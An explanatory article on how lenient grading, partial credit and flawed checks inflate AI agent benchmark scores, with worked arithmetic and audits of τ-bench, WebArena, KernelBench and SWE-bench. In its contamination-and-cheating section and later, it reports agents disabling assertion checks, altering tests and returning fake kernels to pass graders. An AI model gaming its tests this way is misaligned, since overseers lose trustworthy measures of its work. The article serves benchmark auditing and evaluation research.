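# Lenient grading and partial credit in AI agent benchmarks

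## How an agent's run becomes a score

An AI agent benchmark is a set of multi-step tasks and a procedure for measuring how often an AI system completes them. The system is an agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it take actions such as running code or using a browser. These benchmarks cover programming, office work, web browsing, scientific research and computer security, and AI developers publish the results when they release a model. Some are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Developers use those results to decide which safeguards to use or whether to release the model.

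An agent's percentage score depends on the grading as well as on the agent. Lenient grading gives credit for work that did not accomplish the task. Partial credit deliberately rewards the finished part of an unfinished task. Both can raise the published score well above the percentage of tasks the agent completed, and an overly strict grader can lower it below that percentage.

### One booking, from instruction to percentage

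In an invented task, a customer holds a seat on Friday's flight from Lisbon to Oslo and wants to fly on Sunday instead. The agent receives the customer's message, the airline's written policy, and tools for searching flights, changing bookings and charging cards. At the start, the airline's database shows the Friday booking. One attempt at the task is called a run, and the record of every message and tool call in the run is called the transcript.

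Suppose the agent checks the customer's identity, finds a Sunday flight that costs €40 more, gets the customer's agreement and announces that everything is arranged. The announcement doesn't prove that it is. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar example. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

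A grader then evaluates the run. The grader can be a script, a test suite, a person, or a second AI model, called a model judge. It applies one or more checks, a scoring rule turns the results into a grade for the run, and the average over many runs is the reported percentage. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which merged the results of 30 agent benchmarks into one collection, describes this process in general form. By its count, scripts alone grade 17 of the 30 benchmarks, model judges grade six, exact matching is used for four, human reviewers grade one, and two use a mix of methods.

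### What each kind of grader can miss

Exact matching compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the booking task ended with a question about the new departure time and the stored answer was "14:05", the grader would reject "2:05 pm". Such errors can have a large effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the stored answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed that and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software.

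Substring matching looks for the stored answer anywhere in the reply. If the stored answer is "14:05", it accepts a correct reply with extra words, but it also accepts "the flight does not leave at 14:05" and a reply that lists every departure of the day. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audits ten widely used benchmarks and includes a checklist that requires substring graders to guard against negations, replies that list every possible answer, and lucky guesses.

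State comparison checks the state the agent left behind and ignores what the agent said. It is the natural choice for the booking task, but its accuracy depends on the answer key and the fields the key covers. A script that checks only the flight field will pass an agent that moved the booking but charged a stranger's card. If two Sunday flights would have suited the customer and the key lists only one, an agent that books the other will fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for a key that includes every state a successful agent could reach, and for a comparison that also covers the parts of the database the agent should not have changed.

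The keys can be wrong. τ-bench is a real benchmark with airline tasks much like the invented one. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in grading or specification, on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. According to the companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some keys held the wrong passenger details and others required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, has since corrected tasks after outside audits.

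Unit tests are small programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs. They would suit a task such as repairing the function that computes fare differences. A pass means only that the code handled those inputs, so tests that cover too few inputs can pass wrong code. Tests tied to one way of writing the function can also reject code that works.

Model judges and people can grade things no script can, such as whether the agent explained the fare difference clearly. They usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. A model judge is faster and cheaper than a person, but it can give different verdicts on the same run, and developers have to check it against human grades, which are still the usual standard of truth. Even experts disagree about open-ended work, so Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

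All these faults violate conditions that Zhu and colleagues named outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity holds when the grader gives a positive grade exactly when the agent completed the task. A grader violates it by passing an agent that charged a stranger's card, or by failing one that rebooked correctly. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the capability the benchmark is supposed to test. Suppose the customer's ticket does not allow changes, so the right end state is an untouched database. An agent that does nothing then passes an accurate state comparison without having read the policy. Task validity would also fail if the booking tool crashed on every call, because even a capable agent could not complete the task.

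### Three scores from the same ten runs

Of the 30 benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues collected, 18 grade a run with a single pass-or-fail check. The other 12 need a further rule, and the choice of rule can change the result more than the choice of agent.

In this example, the booking task has four equally weighted criteria: the booking shows the Sunday flight, the €40 charge appears on the customer's card, the agent confirmed the customer's identity first, and the agent told the customer the new departure time. For each run j, c_j is the share of criteria met. If the weights differ, c_j is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Out of ten runs, three meet all four criteria, three meet three of them, two meet two, and two meet none.

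| Score | Formula for n runs | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | (number of runs with c_j = 1) / n | 30% |
| Partial-credit | (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) / n | 62.5% |
| Threshold, at 50% | (number of runs with c_j ≥ 0.5) / n | 80% |

The agent rebooked the customer properly three times in ten. The other two figures are arithmetically correct but measure different things. They also depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose that in the two runs that met two criteria, the agent confirmed the customer's identity and read out the Sunday departure time but changed nothing. Each run earns 50%, but would earn 67% if the benchmark's designers doubled the weight of those two conversational criteria.

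In support of partial credit, Anthropic argues that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails at once. A score that requires every check to pass hides that difference. This argument seems right for a developer trying to improve an agent, but less clearly right for a customer, who may prefer an agent that does nothing to one that charges the card without changing the booking. Readers may also mistake a partial-credit score of 62.5% for the share of tasks completed.

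### Where leniency gets in

In two of the runs, the agent talked but changed nothing. Such a run is a failure, but four parts of the grading design could make it a pass.

The check itself can be too lenient. A script that searches the transcript for the Sunday flight number will find it, because the agent read it out. The rubric's wording can also be too loose. A reasonable person could mark "the agent handles the request to change flights" as met, but not "the booking record shows the Sunday flight at the end of the run". Even with the sharper wording, a model judge that sees only the conversation has to infer the state of the database, and it may accept the agent's closing message as proof. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites measurements of judge accuracy from near chance to around 80%. Finally, if the rule that combines the criteria sets a 50% threshold,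 this run passes even when every criterion is marked correctly.

A judge that wrongly marks steps as done and a threshold that is too low need separate fixes. Raising the threshold, for example, does not help if the judge marks the missing database change as present.

### The arithmetic of grader error

The false-pass rate, f_pass, is the share of failed runs that the grader marks as successes. The false-fail rate, f_fail, is the share of successful runs that the grader marks as failures. In one false fail, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy that served the simulated customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked the run as a failure.

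Let p be the agent's true success rate. Reported passes then come from two groups, the successes that the grader recognises and the failures that it lets through:

r = p(1 − f_fail) + (1 − p)f_pass

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its runs (p), and the grader passes 20% of failed runs (f_pass) and fails 5% of successful ones (f_fail). Out of 100 runs, the grader passes on average 28.5 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures. The reported success rate is 42.5%, and about a third of the reported successes are failures.

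Collecting the terms in p gives the straight line r = f_pass + (1 − f_pass − f_fail)p, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classical misclassification relationship. With these error rates, an agent that never succeeds would score 20%, and every 10 points of real improvement would add only 7.5 points to the score.

| True success rate p | Reported rate r | Difference, in points |
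|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 |
| 10% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| 30% | 42.5% | +12.5 |
| 60% | 65% | +5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

The sign changes because the error, r − p, equals (1 − p)f_pass − p f_fail. It is positive only while

p < f_pass / (f_pass + f_fail)

which here is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work a case with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, where the crossing point is 75%. So one and the same grader can inflate the scores of weak agents and depress those of strong ones. It follows that calling a grader "lenient" without saying how good the agents are is incomplete. On a hard benchmark, where nearly every run fails, the false-pass rate is almost all that matters. With p = 2% the grader above would report 21.5%, and about nine in ten of those passes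 would be false.

The same formula covers the combining rule. Seven of the ten booking runs were incomplete, and five of those seven reached the 50% threshold. Reading the threshold score as a completion rate is therefore equivalent to using a grader with a false-pass rate of 5/7 and no false fails. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.8, which matches the 80% threshold score.

False passes inflate scores more when a benchmark reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a grader wrongly passes 20% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, an agent that never succeeds would still pass at least once in five attempts on 67% of tasks. The errors are often not independent, because a flaw in a task's test is present on every attempt. The same tasks then pass each time, so the inflation is smaller.

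### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (r − f_pass) / (1 − f_pass − f_fail)

and (42.5 − 20)/75 returns the 30%. Lee and colleagues take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To use it, an evaluator needs the two error rates, which means having people grade a sample of runs that the grader has also graded.

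That sample has to be fairly large. In the 30% and 10% case, with a reported rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues find that it takes about 200 human-labelled examples to get a confidence interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited machine-graded runs. For the booking grader, their variance formula shows that with 50 human-labelled failures and 50 successes, the estimate of 30% would still be uncertain by about 11 points either way, and about 95% of the variance would come from f_pass. An evaluator testing a weak agent should therefore spend most of the human effort on failed runs. Lee and colleagues propose a version of this in which the evaluator labels a pilot sample of about ten runs of each kind, then divides the remaining labels according to the error rates estimated from the pilot.

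When human labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true failure rate and the judge's error rates together, limiting the error rates to a range that the few human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. Because the paper measures failures, its "false positive" is a good response that the judge marks as bad.

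As f_pass + f_fail approaches 1, the grader's verdicts carry almost no information, and the correction's denominator approaches zero, which magnifies small errors in the inputs. Fiedler shows that this is most dangerous when an evaluator measures the error rates on one model and applies them to another. Suppose agent A truly succeeds 40% of the time and agent B 35%, but B's confident closing summaries raise the judge's false-pass rate to 35%, compared with 20% for A. With a false-fail rate of 5% for both, A scores 50% and B scores 56%. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 40% for A and 48% for B, which widens B's false lead from 6 points to 8.

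Differences of that size do occur, at least in question answering. Fiedler compared two small open models on biology questions and measured 1 − f_pass − f_fail separately for each. With one judge, it was about 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second; with another judge, it was 0.18 and 0.53. In one of the subjects tested, using the same error rates for both models produced a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive. The judges graded single answers, so these results don't show whether judges of long agent runs are as uneven, but there seems to be little reason to assume that they are more consistent.

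### Contamination and cheating

Two other problems can raise a score, and discussions of benchmarks often conflate them with lenient grading. The first is contamination, which means that the model saw the task or its solution during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the exam beforehand. A contaminated agent may really complete the task, in which case the grader is right to pass it and p itself has gone up. Task validity fails, however, because the agent succeeded without needing the capability the task is meant to test.

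Cheating concerns what the agent does during the run. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as taking an out-of-scope or disallowed action to reach the goal in a way the task should not permit. In the booking task, the agent might find the file with the expected database record and copy the record into the database. The database would then be exactly right, but whether the run is a false pass depends on whether "completed" includes "within the rules". The evaluator has to decide this before either error rate can be interpreted.

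In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use a wider definition that covers any exploitation of a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. They separate "solution contamination", where the agent looks up the answer during the run, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a hole in the scoring. Solution contamination here doesn't mean that the answer was in the training data. Grader gaming is possible only when the check is lenient. In at least 0.2% of logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs graded by hidden tests, they found agents disabling assertion checks so that the tests would pass.

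Over-strict tests fail some agents that fixed the bug, but they wrongly fail a contaminated model less often because it can remember details of the original fix. Some SWE-bench Verified tests require details that the problem description never mentions. One requires a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning on that task shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible but the model solved.

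Cheating also makes the false-pass rate depend on the agent. A loose check has a higher false-pass rate for agents that try to exploit it than for those that only pass it by accident. If this year's agents cheat more than last year's, an evaluator who inverts the formula using last year's f_pass will overestimate p. For example, if f_pass has risen from 20% to 35%, an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time will score 53%, and the outdated correction will give 44%.

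## τ-bench, WebArena and KernelBench: checks that pass failed work

Several of the best-known agent benchmarks have had checks that an agent could pass with little or no work, as Zhu and colleagues documented in 2025. They collected 17 agent benchmarks from the release posts and technical reports that eight AI companies published between January 2024 and March 2025, and from award winners at academic conferences. They assessed ten of these in detail, all open-source. Seven had problems with outcome validity, seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

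### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The team scored each benchmark against its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts. Ten items concern task validity, such as whether the agent can access the answer key, whether leftover data from one run can affect the next, and whether the designers have shown that each task is solvable.

Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and which of them apply depends on the type of grader. A model judge needs measured accuracy and some resistance to manipulation. A test suite needs an objective measure of its quality, such as the share of the code it runs. If the tests use random inputs, those inputs have to cover edge cases and be able to expose mistakes.

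Under the last 13 items, which concern reporting, a benchmark should publish its code and report measures of statistical uncertainty, an estimate of how known faults affect the scores, and results for human experts and trivial agents. Daniel Kang, one of the paper's authors, writes in his summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, that eight of the ten benchmarks did not disclose known problems.

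A benchmark earns one point for each applicable item it satisfies, and the two counts of seven include every benchmark that missed at least one item. Some of the misses are minor. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is among the seven with task-validity problems only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-bench Verified is among the seven with outcome-validity problems because it had no objective measure of test quality. "Seven of ten" therefore measures compliance with a checklist, while the team's experiments on individual benchmarks show how wrong the scores were. The experiments also covered OSWorld, where an outdated grader made scores too low, and CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that the team repaired.

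Reporting results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, would have exposed several of the faults with almost no effort. Nine of the ten benchmarks had no such results. The exception was GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which included results for a search engine.

### The agent that does nothing

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, originally had 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 of them, the customer asks for something that the agent can't grant, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database untouched, and the grader requires no particular text in the reply. An agent that exits immediately passes all 19 tasks. It also passes 6% of the retail tasks. The GPT-4o agent that Zhu and colleagues used as a comparison scored 35% on the airline tasks,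 three points below the agent that did nothing.

The grader did not require any sign that the agent had dealt with the request, such as a lookup of the booking or a message refusing the change, though both would appear in the transcript.

The idle agent also looks perfectly reliable. τ-bench penalises inconsistency by reporting pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. A real agent's pass^k falls as k grows, but the idle agent's stays at 38%.

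Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the whole database. Some τ-bench tasks use substring matching, which checks whether the stored answer appears anywhere in the reply but not whether the agent picked it out. Almost any long reply contains an answer like "4", and the full printout contains any answer that is text from the database. This agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. Most of the airline score comes from leaving the database unchanged, however, and the substring flaw accounts for only one extra airline task and about four extra retail tasks.

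Subtracting 38 points from every other agent's score would be a mistake, because an agent that properly refuses a forbidden request deserves its pass. In the notation of the previous section, f_pass is 38% for an agent that fails by doing nothing, but it could be close to zero for one that fails by making wrong bookings. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard that has stopped adding new models, 13 of the 26 agent configurations score below 38%. All 26 use models from 2025. Each of those 13 must have failed at least one task that the idle agent passes, presumably by changing a booking that it should have left alone. So the grader was lenient towards inaction but still penalized harmful actions. For an airline, that is probably better than the reverse, but it makes the score a poor measure of customer service.

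The audit classifies this flaw inconsistently. Its introduction uses the idle agent as an example of a failure of task validity, but its detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and records the flaw under outcome validity. Either classification is defensible. Treating the flaw as one of outcome validity suggests adding a check on the transcript, while treating it as one of task validity suggests changing the task so that a proper refusal leaves a record in the database.

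### What the τ-bench repairs changed

τ-bench has had two successors. τ²-bench, from 2025, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also use tools. The next version followed in March 2026, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement names the main outside audit behind its corrections, Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and credits Anthropic among other contributors. The corrections cover airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra says they resolve wrong expected actions and ambiguities, and bring the grading criteria closer to the actual policies.

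*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the kinds of agent error that decide whether a run succeeds. Each additional error in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Some of this effect probably comes from the grader. If the grade depends mainly on the final database, an error that doesn't change the database has few ways to lower the grade.

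Much of the auditing seems to have started from failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares ways to check the airline tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the transcript, policy and answer key of a failed run and had to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This is a sensible way to find false fails, but it can't find false passes because nobody examines the runs that passed.

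That may be why the idle agent still does well. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the grader on 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, they made wrong versions of the reference solution by removing one step or slightly changing one value. They also made harmless variants, for example by adding an unnecessary lookup. Then they ran every version and included a run that did nothing.

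| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Grader rejects the idle run and every wrong version | 89 |
| Grader rejects the idle run but accepts at least one wrong version | 33 |
| Idle run passes the database comparison | 24 |

The idle run received full marks on 23 of the 24 tasks in the last row. On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the grader caught only 53% of the wrong versions on average, but it rejected none of the harmless variants. Zhang, Bai and colleagues call the benchmark τ²-bench, but Sierra introduced the banking tasks with τ³-bench, so the flaw appears to have remained after the March 2026 repairs.

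All 24 of those tasks are airline tasks. A banking task shows how a database comparison can do better. A customer asks whether her spending qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee, and the agent must verify her identity first. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took a successful run and deleted only the call that logs the verification. The customer still gave her date of birth and address, and the agent still filed the right card application, but the official grader failed the run because the database had no record of the verification. If the airline's tools logged each refusal and the rule behind it, the same kind of comparison would catch an agent that did nothing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) instead uses the transcript to measure separately what the agent did and what it told the customer about the policy.

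Scores have risen a great deal since the GPT-4o result. In Sierra's comparison of text and voice agents, text agents that reason before replying reach about 85%. Agents at that level no longer risk ranking below the idle agent, but the flawed tasks still give the same score to an agent that explains a refusal and one that never answers. The banking tasks are much harder. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of them when Sierra released them, and ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

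The original airline tasks also made good agents look worse than they were. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists accuracies from about 45% to 83% on the tasks without known faults, while *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists accuracies from 32% to 59% on all 50. Researchers have still continued to use the original set. *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train tool-using agents, evaluates agents on all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

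### WebArena: empty replies and unadded numbers

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code repository. Some tasks require an answer and others a change to a site. The original graders combined exact matching, substring matching, checks of the website's state and a model judge. Zhu and colleagues estimated that faults in these checks raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

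Some WebArena questions have no answer, so their stored answer is "N/A". The model judge accepted an empty reply as equivalent, so an agent that did nothing passed about 36 tasks, or 4.4% of the benchmark. A proper check would have required the agent to state that the question had no answer. As in τ-bench, substring matching also passed replies that contained the expected text, regardless of what else they said.

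The judge also accepted an answer with the wrong travel time. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan Airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, without giving a total, and the judge passed it even though the times add up to 53. A grader that required a total could have compared it with 63.

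The state checks examined only the part of the website that the task concerned, so they missed any damage elsewhere on the site.

The software company ServiceNow now maintains a corrected edition of WebArena. Its team audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and added checks of the site's underlying data, according to *WebArena Verified*. Agents must reply in a fixed structure that includes a status code, so an empty reply should no longer pass as "N/A". ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that a script replaces the model judge. The instructions now tell the agent what format the answer should take, and the script checks for an exact match. The old graders had evidently been too strict as well as too lenient, since the new edition reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent that the team tested.

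Exact checks have introduced a new problem, because they can fail agents that completed the task. For some tasks, the corrected edition looks for a particular network request from the agent's browser. That request is good evidence that a browser agent did the work, but an agent that makes the same change through the site's programming interface never sends it, so its absence proves little about other agents. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presented an agent of this kind and needed a common grader that judged both kinds by the answer or the final state of the site.

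Not all studies use the corrected edition. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses 400 of the original tasks with the original graders, sampled so that at least 120 rely on string matching. *Web$hell* (2026), from the same month, uses the corrected edition but leaves out 23 tasks because the Wikipedia data they need could no longer be downloaded. The two studies' success rates are not comparable, even though both come from WebArena.

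On the original benchmark, Steel.dev listed a score of 71.6% in October 2026 for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. An error of up to five points is small compared with the progress that score represents, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems. Agents also still fail under better grading. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people reviewed all 165 tasks in a shorter version of the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 had 102 failed runs in the strongest setting. Most of those runs involved ordinary agent errors such as endless scrolling, unfinished searches and premature answers.

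### KernelBench: correct on the inputs it happened to receive

In KernelBench, a model writes GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out numerical operations on graphics chips. Each of the 250 problems comes with a reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The grader runs the model's kernel and the reference on the same random inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance.

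The random inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout. One kernel that passed would read uninitialised memory whenever the number of parallel threads exceeded the size of the data, which never happened with the official inputs. To estimate how common such errors were, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each of the simplest problems and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to find possible flaws and write tests for them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of kernels from Sakana AI's kernel-writing system. KernelBench's checks had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

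That figure comes from one system's output, and it depends on what "correct" means. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the shapes fixed in *KernelBench-Verified*, their stricter edition of the benchmark, arguing that writing a kernel for one particular shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) argues instead that a kernel is implicitly required to work for the whole class of shapes it declares. Both positions are reasonable, and the benchmark could settle the matter by specifying in the prompt which shapes the kernel must support. Until it does, some of the 31 points may come from kernels that did what the task required.

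KernelBench has also passed a kernel that was clearly wrong. The kernel was meant to perform ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, but KernelBench's standard inputs are never negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test's shape and returned the input unchanged, and it passed with a reported speedup of 374 times. Inputs with negative values would have exposed the error.

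The tolerance can hide even more. A kernel passes if, for every element, its output g differs from the reference f by no more than

0.01 + 0.01 × |f|

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 elements, the average share is about 0.0000025, roughly four thousand times smaller than the fixed part of the tolerance. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes this problem every time, so running more random tests wouldn't help.

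Du and colleagues also measured how often the official check misses a fault. They altered correct kernels using fixed rules, each of which introduced one small fault, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. This gave 7,384 faulty kernels for which they could produce a valid input that exposed the fault. The official check passed 16.9% of them, but the rate varied widely by type of fault.

| Kind of fault | Share missed | Why |
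|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8.7% | Random inputs exercise most of the arithmetic |
| Boundary | 22.9% | The sizes divide evenly, so code for leftover elements never runs |
| Synchronisation | 27.8% | Small, regular workloads rarely cause threads to collide |
| Precision | 78.6% | The tolerance absorbs the error |

The 16.9% false-pass rate is for artificial faults, and a model's own mistakes could be a different mix. Developers also use checks like KernelBench's as the reward when they train models to write kernels. This training can make the mix worse by rewarding faults that the check misses.

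KernelBench-Verified, whose authors include one of KernelBench's original designers, adds tests with hidden inputs. These tests use the standard input values unchanged, multiplied by 3, divided by 100 and with their signs reversed. It also cuts the tolerance to a tenth of its old value. Du and colleagues found that these changes raised the share of faults caught by 8.5 percentage points. The tighter tolerance accounted for slightly more than half of that gain. The new inputs have the same shapes as the standard ones, so they can't expose errors that appear only at other shapes.

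Harsher tests eventually fail correct work. Two correct kernels can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results because of rounding, and extreme inputs magnify the difference. When Du and colleagues reconstructed another published test method that used very large values, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They got better results with two carefully chosen inputs per problem, one random and one selected to expose the remaining faults. These caught 98% of the faults, or 94.8% when tested on faults not used to select the inputs. The official check uses five random inputs and catches 83.1%.

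By May 2026 the strongest models could write kernels that passed the stricter check on nearly every problem. With five attempts per problem, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 99% of the problems at the two easier levels and 96% at the hardest. Its average speedup over PyTorch changed more, falling from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from a fairer PyTorch baseline, which used a hardware feature that the old comparison had left off. On the simplest problems, however, the hidden inputs alone reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. A few false passes can inflate the average this much because fake kernels are often extremely fast. Among 100 problems, replacing one ordinary kernel with one that appears 374 times faster raises the geometric mean by about 6%.

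KernelBench's grader also ran the reference implementation before the model's kernel. The kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its own output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, fixed this in its own copy of the grader by running the model's kernel first.

### SWE-Lancer: tests within the agent's reach

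In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the agent could alter the tests that graded its work. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that did so could score 100% without finishing a single job. The benchmark provided no evidence that the tests it ran were the ones its designers had written. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach until the work is finished, and then running them in a clean environment, would provide that evidence.

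An agent can pass τ-bench tasks by giving up, but it can exploit SWE-Lancer's flaw only by interfering with the tests. The 100% is therefore the most an agent could score by cheating, and the flaw did not affect the scores of agents that left the tests alone. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite a later exploit of a similar weakness that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task, because the official graders accepted results from an environment that the agent or its code could modify.

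## SWE-bench Verified: patches that pass the tests but not review

On SWE-bench, an agent can pass the tests without modifying them and still submit code that doesn't work. Agents also write working code that a project's developers would reject. SWE-bench Verified counts both kinds of patch as successes.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or turn down. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the human fix, and must produce a patch, which is a set of edits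 to the code.

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. About 60% of tasks have only one such test. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The median task has 51 of these. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups, with no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues, who created the original SWE-bench, warned that tests alone can't guarantee reliable code.

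Most published scores come from smaller sets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 relatively self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI chose with the help of 93 software developers, who removed tasks with vague descriptions or with tests so specific that they would reject good fixes. The developers screened mainly for problems that would make good fixes fail, and many tests that accept bad fixes remained.

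One example is an issue in seaborn, a plotting library, where a curve-fitting function needs to handle missing data. A patch from an IBM agent removes missing values from the x list and the y list separately. If one of five points lacks both values, four of each remain, and the function fits its curve. The fail-to-pass test covers only data with gaps in both lists, so the patch passes. But if the point lacks only its x value, four x values and five y values remain, and the function stops with an error. The human fix handles both cases. The pass-to-pass tests can't catch the mistake because they cover only behaviour that already worked before the fix.

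### How many passing patches are wrong

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the seaborn error by adding tests. GPT-4o read the issue, the code and the existing tests, and wrote new ones. The system ran these on the human fix and on every agent patch that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two authors reviewed the case by hand. They found that wrong patches had passed on 26 of the 500 Verified tasks (5.2%) and 23 of the 300 Lite tasks (7.7%). On those 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong, as were 170 of 599 on the 23 Lite tasks.

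They also found a fault in the parser SWE-bench uses to extract test results from a text log. It mishandled entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected parser, 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite turned out to have failed. Some patches had both problems, so the combined totals were 169 wrong patches on Verified and 176 on Lite.

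These corrections changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions on Verified (24.4%) and 18 of 44 on Lite (40.9%), though the scores moved little. The leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the agent that had been second at 54.2%.

UTBoost could find only the errors caught by the tests GPT-4o wrote, and later searches found many more. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noted that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. They ran each project's full set of tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 68 failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

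Wang and colleagues then used a model to write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the human fix. They found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches. A patch that behaves differently from the human fix isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this inflated scores by about 6 points. If many of the undecided patches are also wrong, this estimate is too low.

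In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. They ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, while UTBoost's added tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent that had earned it dropped to fifth place.

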